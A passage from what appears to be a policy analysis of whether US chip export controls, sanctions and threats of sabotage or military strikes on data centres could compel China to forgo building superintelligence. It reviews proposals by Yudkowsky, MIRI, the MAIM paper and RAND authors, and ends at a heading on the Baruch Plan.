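Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres, which American law did not prevent (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). BIS restricted such rentals on November 19. Under the new rule, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, while leading developers train models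 on tens of thousands of chips or more. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between buildings. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

Congress is about to go further. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export control bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the Match Act targets chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. Support for the new controls grew this December after lawmakers asked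 Nvidia's chief executive whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

### Pressure without a demand

Washington can slow China's AI development just by keeping chips out of Chinese hands. To compel China with these controls, it would have to tell Beijing what to do and lift them once Beijing had done it, because permanent controls give Beijing no reason to comply.

None of the American controls has come with a demand that China make AI safer. BIS justified the 2022 rules by citing China's military, its weapons of mass destruction and its human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced computing, and Beijing cannot grant such a lead in exchange for a reward.

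The rule on H200 chips already has many conditions, so adding one on safety would have been easy. A seller must show that exports will not delay orders from American customers. It may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before they leave the country. But the laboratory tests only the chips' performance, and the rule does not require anyone to test the AI that the buyer trains on them.

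The November rule is even further from a safety demand, because it depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that tested every model for loss of control would need the same licence as one that tested nothing. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions. Its announcement referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

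The United States came closest to exchanging chips for policy in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of Biden's presidency. The framework would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could have doubled its allowance of chips. But China was not eligible for this offer, which was mostly meant to prevent theft and smuggling. Trump's administration never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule rescinded most of it.

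The United States has used access to chips to bargain with China over issues unrelated to superintelligence. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs and controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars and weapons. When the Trump administration again allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. So chip controls are negotiable, at least under Trump. China also showed that it could apply economic pressure of its own, and its demand was much clearer than the Americans' was.

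### What Chinese developers have lost

Chinese developers are short of compute. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and setting daily limits for free users of its chatbot (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Both examples concern serving customers rather than training new models, but a company with too few chips has to divide them between the two.

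There is less evidence about training. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened. One source also blamed Zhipu's delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation.

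A rough calculation shows how Moonshot's delay would affect the gap with the United States. Suppose each major model is three months behind the best American one at release, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag rises from three months to nine and averages six. With a release every year, it rises from three months to 15 and averages nine. The longer lag would help someone who wants an American lead, but it is far from a halt, and other Chinese companies might release better models in between.

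Developers also adapt. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says a new design makes it as good as models about three or four times its size. Distillation could also weaken the controls, as Reuters noted in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). And some banned chips may be getting through. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with some of Nvidia's best chips, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would have covered about 256 chips, too few to train a leading model.

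Controls on one country also do little to reduce total computing power. Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after October, though the new rule may not be the only reason. If American developers rent what Chinese developers give up, the controls affect who is likely to build superintelligence more than whether it gets built.

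### China's own chips

The controls will become less effective if China learns to make good chips in large numbers. It was still far from doing so in 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia, by comparison, sells millions. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Huawei's factories also lack ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it hard to match the quality of Nvidia's chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of such a machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

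Washington therefore has several years in which China will badly want foreign chips, but using the controls also encourages China to develop its own. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale again. They apparently preferred a shortage to dependence on a supplier that might stop deliveries. The more Chinese leaders think this way, the less they would give up to have the controls lifted.

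### Winning first and setting terms later

Some supporters of chip controls have a plan for turning a lead in AI into influence over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one version in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China in building it. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer Beijing a deal. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. He expected China's leaders to agree because they would know they could not win.

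Amodei proposed something similar in an October 2024 essay, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in his reply, *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot to win over more and more countries. Its isolated adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which meant giving up competing with democracies. That demand is clear, but it concerns power rather than keeping AI under control.

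A lead can also be useful without any deal. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund, made this argument in 2024, and Amodei now relies on it more than on the idea of an eventual bargain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. His September proposal combined a slowdown with measures to widen the lead. Anthropic makes the same case for a lead in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies mostly need to avoid squandering the advantage they already have.

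The plan to dictate terms requires the American lead to last through the negotiations. That lead is three to eight months, depending on the test, whereas the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years to negotiate. Aschenbrenner would reply that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. But the United States and China would then have to negotiate within weeks, while the leading country was developing AI faster than ever and its risk of losing control of it was highest.

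China's leaders might also not believe they had lost. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. A demonstration could settle the disagreement, but the leading country would have to reveal what its AI could do, perhaps by using it against China. Spies might also steal enough to make the lead short-lived.

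Even an undisputed lead has a drawback, because a country that expects to win demands more before it agrees to stop. With the last section's invented numbers (a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 95% chance of an American victory), China would accept almost any terms, but the United States would want nearly all the value of an agreement. If the main danger is loss of control, American reluctance to stop matters more than Chinese willingness, because the leader is closest to losing control.

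Tegmark's objection is more basic. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so a coalition that won the race could not use AGI to coerce other states. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies and then press the rest of the world to do the same. People who expect control to be fairly easy will not accept this argument, but they also have less need of China's agreement on safety.

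Beijing sees the strategy as containment, as the Chinese response to Amodei's September proposal showed. Some people outside China also think the plan is about more than safety, as the title of the article *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* suggests. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs might not reassure Beijing either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, quotes an interview in which he said that the race would decide "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives". If the party took this seriously, it would be unlikely to rely on the winner's promise for its survival.

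The technology analyst Paul Triolo goes further in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He argues that American policy has blocked progress on international AI safety rules, since no such rules can work without China. He also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks cooperation with China would serve American interests much better than confrontation (*Panda vs. Eagle*, 2024).

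Triolo's claim that the policy has blocked progress is too strong. The controls give each side a reason to doubt the other's motives, but the two have kept talking. Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024, two years after the controls began, that humans should control nuclear weapons. In July 2026 a dispute broke out over whether Moonshot had copied American models and used banned chips. Yu saw it as a threat to cooperation (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026), but Trump and Xi still met in September, while Washington argued over chip controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

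### What research on sanctions finds

The best-known study of whether economic sanctions change a government's policy is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, first published in 1985. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what was wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. In the 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, 34% of 204 cases succeeded. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when they sought a modest change of policy and about 30% of the time when they sought a major one.

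The political scientist Robert Pape thought these figures much too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the 1990 edition. He concluded that force or the threat of it had decided 18, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. That left five successes, about 4% of the 115 cases.

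Elliott replied that governments seldom use sanctions alone, so it makes little sense to count only the cases where nothing else helped. That is fair for sanctions in general, but Pape's count matters more here. If sanctions on a determined adversary usually need force behind them, a government that wanted to rely on chip controls might also have to be ready to threaten an attack. But both counts leave out many threats that worked without being carried out. Washington can no longer make such a threat with the chips it already withholds, though it could still threaten to cut off those it allows.

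In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, explained why adversaries are so hard to coerce. A government that expects more conflicts with the same country worries that conceding will weaken it in the next one and invite more demands. Canada can give way to the United States in a trade dispute without fearing for its security, but China would expect the United States to use any slowdown in Chinese AI against it.

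Other conditions for success are only partly present. Sanctions work better when they are costly to the target and it can't buy the goods elsewhere. China can't easily buy advanced chips elsewhere for now, because so few companies can make them. The cost is large for Moonshot but probably small for the Chinese economy as a whole, which depends much less on frontier AI. Hufbauer and his colleagues also found that sanctions usually work better when imposed all at once, because tightening them slowly gives the target time to adjust. The United States has tightened chip controls over four years, "in fits and starts" as Morrison Foerster put it, and China has used the time to build up its own industry.

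The target also has to believe that the pressure will end if it complies. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to help Soviet Jews. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement because of that condition, and emigration fell. The law applied to Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians became free to leave. If Congress now writes chip controls into law, Trump will have less freedom to ease them, and Chinese officials will have good reason to doubt any offer he makes.

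Sanctions have sometimes helped limit a dangerous technology. In 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its enrichment of uranium and accept close inspections, in return for relief from sanctions that had cut deeply into its oil exports. The demand was specific, China and Russia supported it, and the agreement set out which sanctions would end and when. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could conclude from this that such a deal is possible, but that the next American president may not honour it.

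### A demand that chips could support

Given this record, chip controls seem very unlikely to make China give up superintelligence. They might help secure a smaller concession, such as tests for loss of control before a company trains or releases a larger model, with the results open to foreign experts. China's standards committee already recommends some testing, so Beijing could present this as its own policy.

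Rented computing power would suit such a demand better than chips sold to China. Washington can't take back a chip once it is in China, but a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the same day. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals. BIS could grant them to Chinese companies that passed agreed tests and withdraw them from companies that stopped testing. This would be compellence in Schelling's sense, and the companies could end the pressure by meeting the demand.

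Matt Sheehan's warning about trading chips for safety would still apply, since a company might do only the minimum needed to keep its licence. The offer would also give Chinese developers more computing power, which could bring dangerous AI closer if the tests were poor. And Beijing would have to let its leading companies depend on data centres that an American agency could shut them out of, after years of trying to escape that kind of dependence.

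## Threats of sabotage and attack

Economic sanctions on a determined adversary often need force behind them. Several people who want to prevent superintelligence think a treaty would too, and some think force could work without a treaty. They propose that governments threaten to sabotage or destroy any project that might produce a superintelligence, though their proposals differ on who would threaten whom.

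### Force as the backing for a treaty

The best-known proposal came from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in TIME in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

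Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Two days later he added a note saying he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. He meant that the members should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He also wanted them to say so clearly beforehand, because he thinks both world wars began when countries misjudged what others would fight over. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

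Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares has since told The Spectator much the same, including that the rule should cover a rogue state with nuclear weapons. Neither man wants individuals to use violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky contrasted lawful force with violence by individuals, which he thinks would be useless because stopping one company or researcher leaves the others free to continue.

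The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues turns the idea into a procedure. A country that suspects another of cheating first complains to it. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, an Executive Council, which the United States and China would run at first, can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Except in an emergency, members are supposed to try measures such as visa bans, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force.

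As a last resort, any member may sabotage the project, or seize or destroy its chips. The attacker must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI chips, and the members may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. Similar agreements often leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues think a threat deters better when everyone knows about it.

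MIRI proposes starting with inducements for countries that stay outside the coalition. Members could use the coalition's computing power for safe purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and might be unable to sell AI services to members. Pressure would then grow, as it did on North Korea through crippling sanctions and on Iran through repeated sabotage. Neither example is very encouraging, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

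The procedure also works better against a small country than against a great power. If the United States accused China, it would be accusing one of the Council's two original members. The United States would probably have to act alone and then rely on China's promise not to retaliate.

RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) relies mainly on persuasion and gives force a much smaller role. Its author, the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, urges Trump to make a deal with China that nobody will build superintelligence, while American companies go on competing in ordinary AI. If Trump needs to apply pressure, he can threaten cyberattacks on data centres used to break the deal. But Hausenloy thinks the threat "may not be necessary", because many Chinese scientists and some officials already worry about the danger.

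### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most debated proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not need a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM as the claim that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage deters such bids. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

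If one country is close to building a superintelligence, its rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. The rival may be destroyed along with everyone else if the first country loses control of the superintelligence, and will be at that country's mercy if it keeps control. The first country can foresee that its rival would try to stop it, so it doesn't try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the steps a worried state might take, escalating from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally a wider conflict. They expect that strikes will probably be unnecessary.

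They also think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, whether or not anyone has announced it. They expect countries to break a treaty that is not backed by force. The standoff, which is not meant to last for decades, would postpone superintelligence and give each side a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to lose them.

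In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates this prediction from the recommendation that often accompanies it. He rests the prediction on three premises. He thinks it is about 70% likely that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60% likely that China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months, and 60% likely that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Together these give MAIM about a 25% chance of slowing AI by six months or more.

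The figures are guesses, and the premises affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. But the figures show that a result can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely. In Delaney's argument, China makes the threats because the United States is ahead. Coercing China would reverse the roles, which would make some of the steps harder.

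### Seeing the project in time

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American one, because Chinese intelligence is good, American AI companies are not secure enough to keep it out, and AI would probably take months or years to go from automating research to overwhelming power. Beijing could still be surprised, either by a sudden breakthrough or because its own experts doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report how well a model performs, but predicting how it will change the balance of power is harder.

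American spies would have the same trouble in China, and perhaps more. Foreigners can test the models that Chinese companies release, but a secret state project would release nothing. Even for public models, estimates of how far China lags behind the United States differ by several months. That uncertainty would make a decision to sabotage a project risky, and a decision to bomb it riskier.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats a critique of MAIM that he and two RAND colleagues made earlier. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and a mistake could be disastrous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes such a mistake, in which a government wrongly concludes, perhaps because its rival has started hiding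 its work, that the rival is training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data centre, and fires missiles at the site.

### Where the line is

In nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is easy to recognise, because a nuclear explosion either happens or it doesn't. But AI improves gradually, so a country can add a few more chips and train a slightly larger model each month without doing anything that obviously justifies an attack.

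Recursive self-improvement is the most popular candidate for a red line, but it is probably too vague to use. On a strict reading, both countries have crossed the line or are about to, because AI already does much of the work of building new AI, while on a loose reading, nobody will know they have crossed it until it is too late to act.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argued in 2025 that deterrence needs a clear line well before the point of danger, so that there is time to detect a violation and respond. The draft agreement sets such a line by capping the computing power used in training. A government could try to enforce a similar cap by threat alone, but it would have to tell its rival what the cap was and why, which would already be a step toward negotiation.

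Delaney collects two replies to the objection. The first is that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. The second is that a state can show where its line is by starting with mild sabotage and waiting for a response. Both replies are reasonable for a slow contest but weaker in an intelligence explosion, when the two sides might have only weeks to understand each other's signals.

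### Whether sabotage would work

The case for sabotage rests on how concentrated AI development is. The largest models need enormous data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals would have years to interfere.

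Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Destroying only the largest few might delay a particular training run but probably wouldn't stop a determined national effort. If the leading country built superintelligence before the attack, it might be able to prevent the attack, so the threat could encourage it to rush to finish.

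*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether cyberattacks would work. Even states with highly skilled hackers have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target during a war, and AI companies may soon use large numbers of AI agents to find and fix security flaws in their systems. If covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become much more dangerous.

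Better methods would also reduce the effect of a successful attack over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country that lost eight-ninths of its chips could match its old results two years later with the remaining ninth. It would still be far behind where it would have been without the attack, and China would find the lost chips harder to replace than the United States would. Sabotage could therefore delay progress, but a government that wanted a lasting halt would have to keep attacking.

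Washington would hardly need to sabotage the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since it can already restrict that supply through export licences.

### Whether the target would believe the threat

An American threat to attack will deter China's leaders only if they believe the president would carry it out, whether or not he really would.

Chinese leaders have some reason to doubt an American threat, because attacks on another great power's civilian data centres are far outside normal practice, although states hack each other all the time. Washington could discount a Chinese threat just as easily. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. He also thinks an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but by then deterrence would have failed to prevent a war.

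A more serious difficulty is that a country will expect an attack only if it thinks its rival regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous or a path to dominance. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that governments "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was science fiction, they would struggle to imagine anyone starting a war over it, and might go ahead without realising how much they had frightened Washington. Before threats could deter them, they would have to be persuaded at least that the American fear was real.

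### Whether the target would back down

In Delaney's version, the United States gives in because its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might make this easier by offering to limit its own AI, and an American president could say he was slowing down for safety. But politicians might call any concession a surrender, and the United States could move its projects underground and continue them.

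China has at least as many reasons to resist. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States apologised and said it was a mistake, but large crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Chinese officials still bring up the bombing. A deliberate attack on Chinese soil would be much harder for the Party to overlook. Covert sabotage is easier to tolerate, because a government can pretend nothing happened. But if the public doesn't know about the sabotage and the government isn't sure who did it, the government learns less about what to avoid.

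Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued in an earlier article that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because it lacks the near certainty of devastating retaliation that made nuclear deterrence effective. Sabotage might delay an AI project by only a few months, and a leader who expected to win everything might accept that delay.

Even if MAIM worked, some people who fear superintelligence might not want it. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much more likely researchers would be to learn to control superintelligence if they had extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one the United States dominated. Someone who thinks the control problem is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks the problem is mostly solved will consider that risk far too high.

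### Threatening a nuclear-armed state

In the early 1960s, American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this as a sign of what frightened states will consider. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who wasn't interested in helping, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Since the United States didn't attack China when it was poor and had no nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to do so now that China has several hundred.

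Unlike a weak state, China can answer an attack with missiles that reach American cities, so an American president would have to weigh the danger from a Chinese AI project against the danger of attacking it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the project brings a 10% risk of extinction. A strike would cut this only to 8%, because China would rebuild and other developers would continue, and it would carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. The strike makes sense only if a nuclear war would be less than 40% as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain, so for him a strike might cut the risk from 95% to 50%. He would then favour it even if a nuclear war were just as bad as extinction.

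Chinese officials would therefore find the threat only as believable as the American government's fear of superintelligence. They would notice that Trump wants to stay ahead, and would probably conclude either that he was bluffing or that he wanted to protect America's lead. Neither conclusion would give them much reason to fear superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases, and in June Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers deep inside Russia. Nobody responded with a nuclear weapon, and a limited strike on a data centre might not draw a nuclear response either. But these countries were already in conflict, and none of the attacks threatened to decide who would dominate the world. Milder forms of pressure, such as hacking, are the most believable threats against China but the least likely to stop a large project.

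### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Past cases come mostly from the Middle East, and the targets were mostly countries without nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. In a note on his TIME essay, Yudkowsky cites this as a precedent, arguing that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, came close to the opposite conclusion in 2011. The Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and Iraq's interest in weapons had been unfocused. After the attack, and perhaps because of it, Saddam Hussein began a secret and much larger programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Foreign governments didn't understand how far it had got until after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors dismantled it.

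In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert, and Syria is not known to have tried to build another. This is the strongest evidence that force can work, but Syria was weak, had depended on North Korean help, and fell into civil war four years later.

In about 2010, Stuxnet, a cyberattack that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, destroyed around 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them, and its production soon recovered. The attack may still have given diplomats time and made an Israeli air strike seem less urgent. But Iran did not accept strict limits on enrichment until the 2015 agreement.

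Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The attacks did a lot of damage but left other countries knowing less about what remained.

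These attacks usually caused some delay, and in Iraq and Iran they also led the governments to hide the work better. Concealment would matter even more with AI, because outsiders need to know what a rival is training. A hidden data centre is easier to find than a hidden stock of uranium, since it uses so much electricity. But a country that expected attacks could spread the work over many smaller sites.

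Military threats seem to have a similar record. The political scientist Todd Sechser collected about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it didn't get one. More threats failed than succeeded, although the states making them were usually much stronger. Sechser's explanation, much like Drezner's for sanctions, is that targets resist because they expect further demands. He and Matthew Fuhrmann also found that states with nuclear weapons were no better at this kind of coercion than states without them. Nuclear weapons are useful for deterring an attack but much less useful for making another country give something up.

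### Can force create belief?

A government that stops developing superintelligence because of a threat still believes what it did before, so it has a reason to hide its work and to start again once the threat weakens. That risk may be tolerable for a year or two, but a halt lasting decades would require every future president of the threatening country to be willing to attack.

Using force can also lead China to the wrong conclusion. If the United States risked a war to stop a Chinese project, China's leaders would learn that Americans considered the technology enormously important, but not necessarily that it was uncontrollable. Taking that risk would prove that the United States was afraid, but China couldn't tell from the attack alone whether Americans feared losing control of the technology or losing their lead, since either fear could lead to the same attack.

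Threats of attack, like sanctions, work only if the target believes that complying will end the pressure. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

A frightening crisis can sometimes change minds, though. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control of events. But neither had ever doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous. It would also not be sensible to choose such a crisis as a way to persuade anyone, and the two leaders were lucky to survive this one.

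The best argument for deterrence may be that it gains time. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that even a temporary standoff could give researchers longer to work on safety and governments longer to negotiate. But a standoff could also make AI more inclined to seek power, because countries would want to train systems that could outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy. The paper doesn't settle which effect would be larger, or whether a standoff would be more likely than an open race to end in nuclear war.

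### When the threatener is building the same thing

If Washington threatened to attack Chinese companies for trying to build superintelligence while American companies were also trying to build it, Beijing would correctly see the threat as a demand that China accept second place. The threat would give China another reason to want superintelligence, as protection against the United States.

Most of the proposals avoid this problem by binding both sides. Yudkowsky wrote that China must be able to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage, and the MIRI draft would stop American development along with everyone else's. A country that had already halted could ask others to do the same, and giving up its lead would be better evidence that it feared superintelligence than any threat would be.

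MAIM is also mutual in that each country may threaten the other, but in practice it would restrain the leader first. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so its companies are more likely to alarm China than Chinese companies are to alarm the United States. An American government that took MAIM seriously would have to accept that China might sabotage American projects, and even make the sabotage easier. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two sides to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and won't need to bomb it. But it is hard to let Chinese intelligence into a data centre and keep everyone else out. Weaker security would also help thieves, and Hendrycks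 and colleagues want to keep powerful models away from terrorists.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr would give nearly the opposite advice. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so there will be no single moment when one country can disarm the rest. If so, threats of preventive attack are more dangerous than what they are meant to prevent. He also thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had a reason to attack first. Under MAIM, each side's safety would depend on attacking in time.

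He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to hurt. For the United States, this would include dispersing and protecting data centres and preparing power grids and other essential services for AI-assisted attacks.

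Such a promise has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Under the agreement, they exchange lists of those sites every January, and they have kept doing so even though they have fought since then and still distrust each other deeply. Such an agreement requires little of either side, is fairly easy to understand, and removes one reason for panic.

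Mazarr's plan would do little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Hidden and well-protected data centres would be harder to inspect as well as to bomb, and he wants American AI development to continue. The plan is attractive if the main danger is a war that starts because one government fears the other's AI. It would help less if the main danger is that both governments lose control of what they build, because both would keep building.

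## Distrust and the checking of promises

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents both came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and each wanted to stop developing it if the other did. They might still carry on, because each would fear that the other was secretly cheating. To rule that out, both would have to let foreigners into data centres full of military and commercial secrets. Neither could be sure that the other country's next leader would keep the promise.

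Verification can make states less afraid that others will cheat, but it also makes them more afraid of exposure and does little to reassure them about future leaders. American and Soviet diplomats faced the same difficulties in 1946, when they discussed putting atomic energy under international control.

### The Baruch Plan

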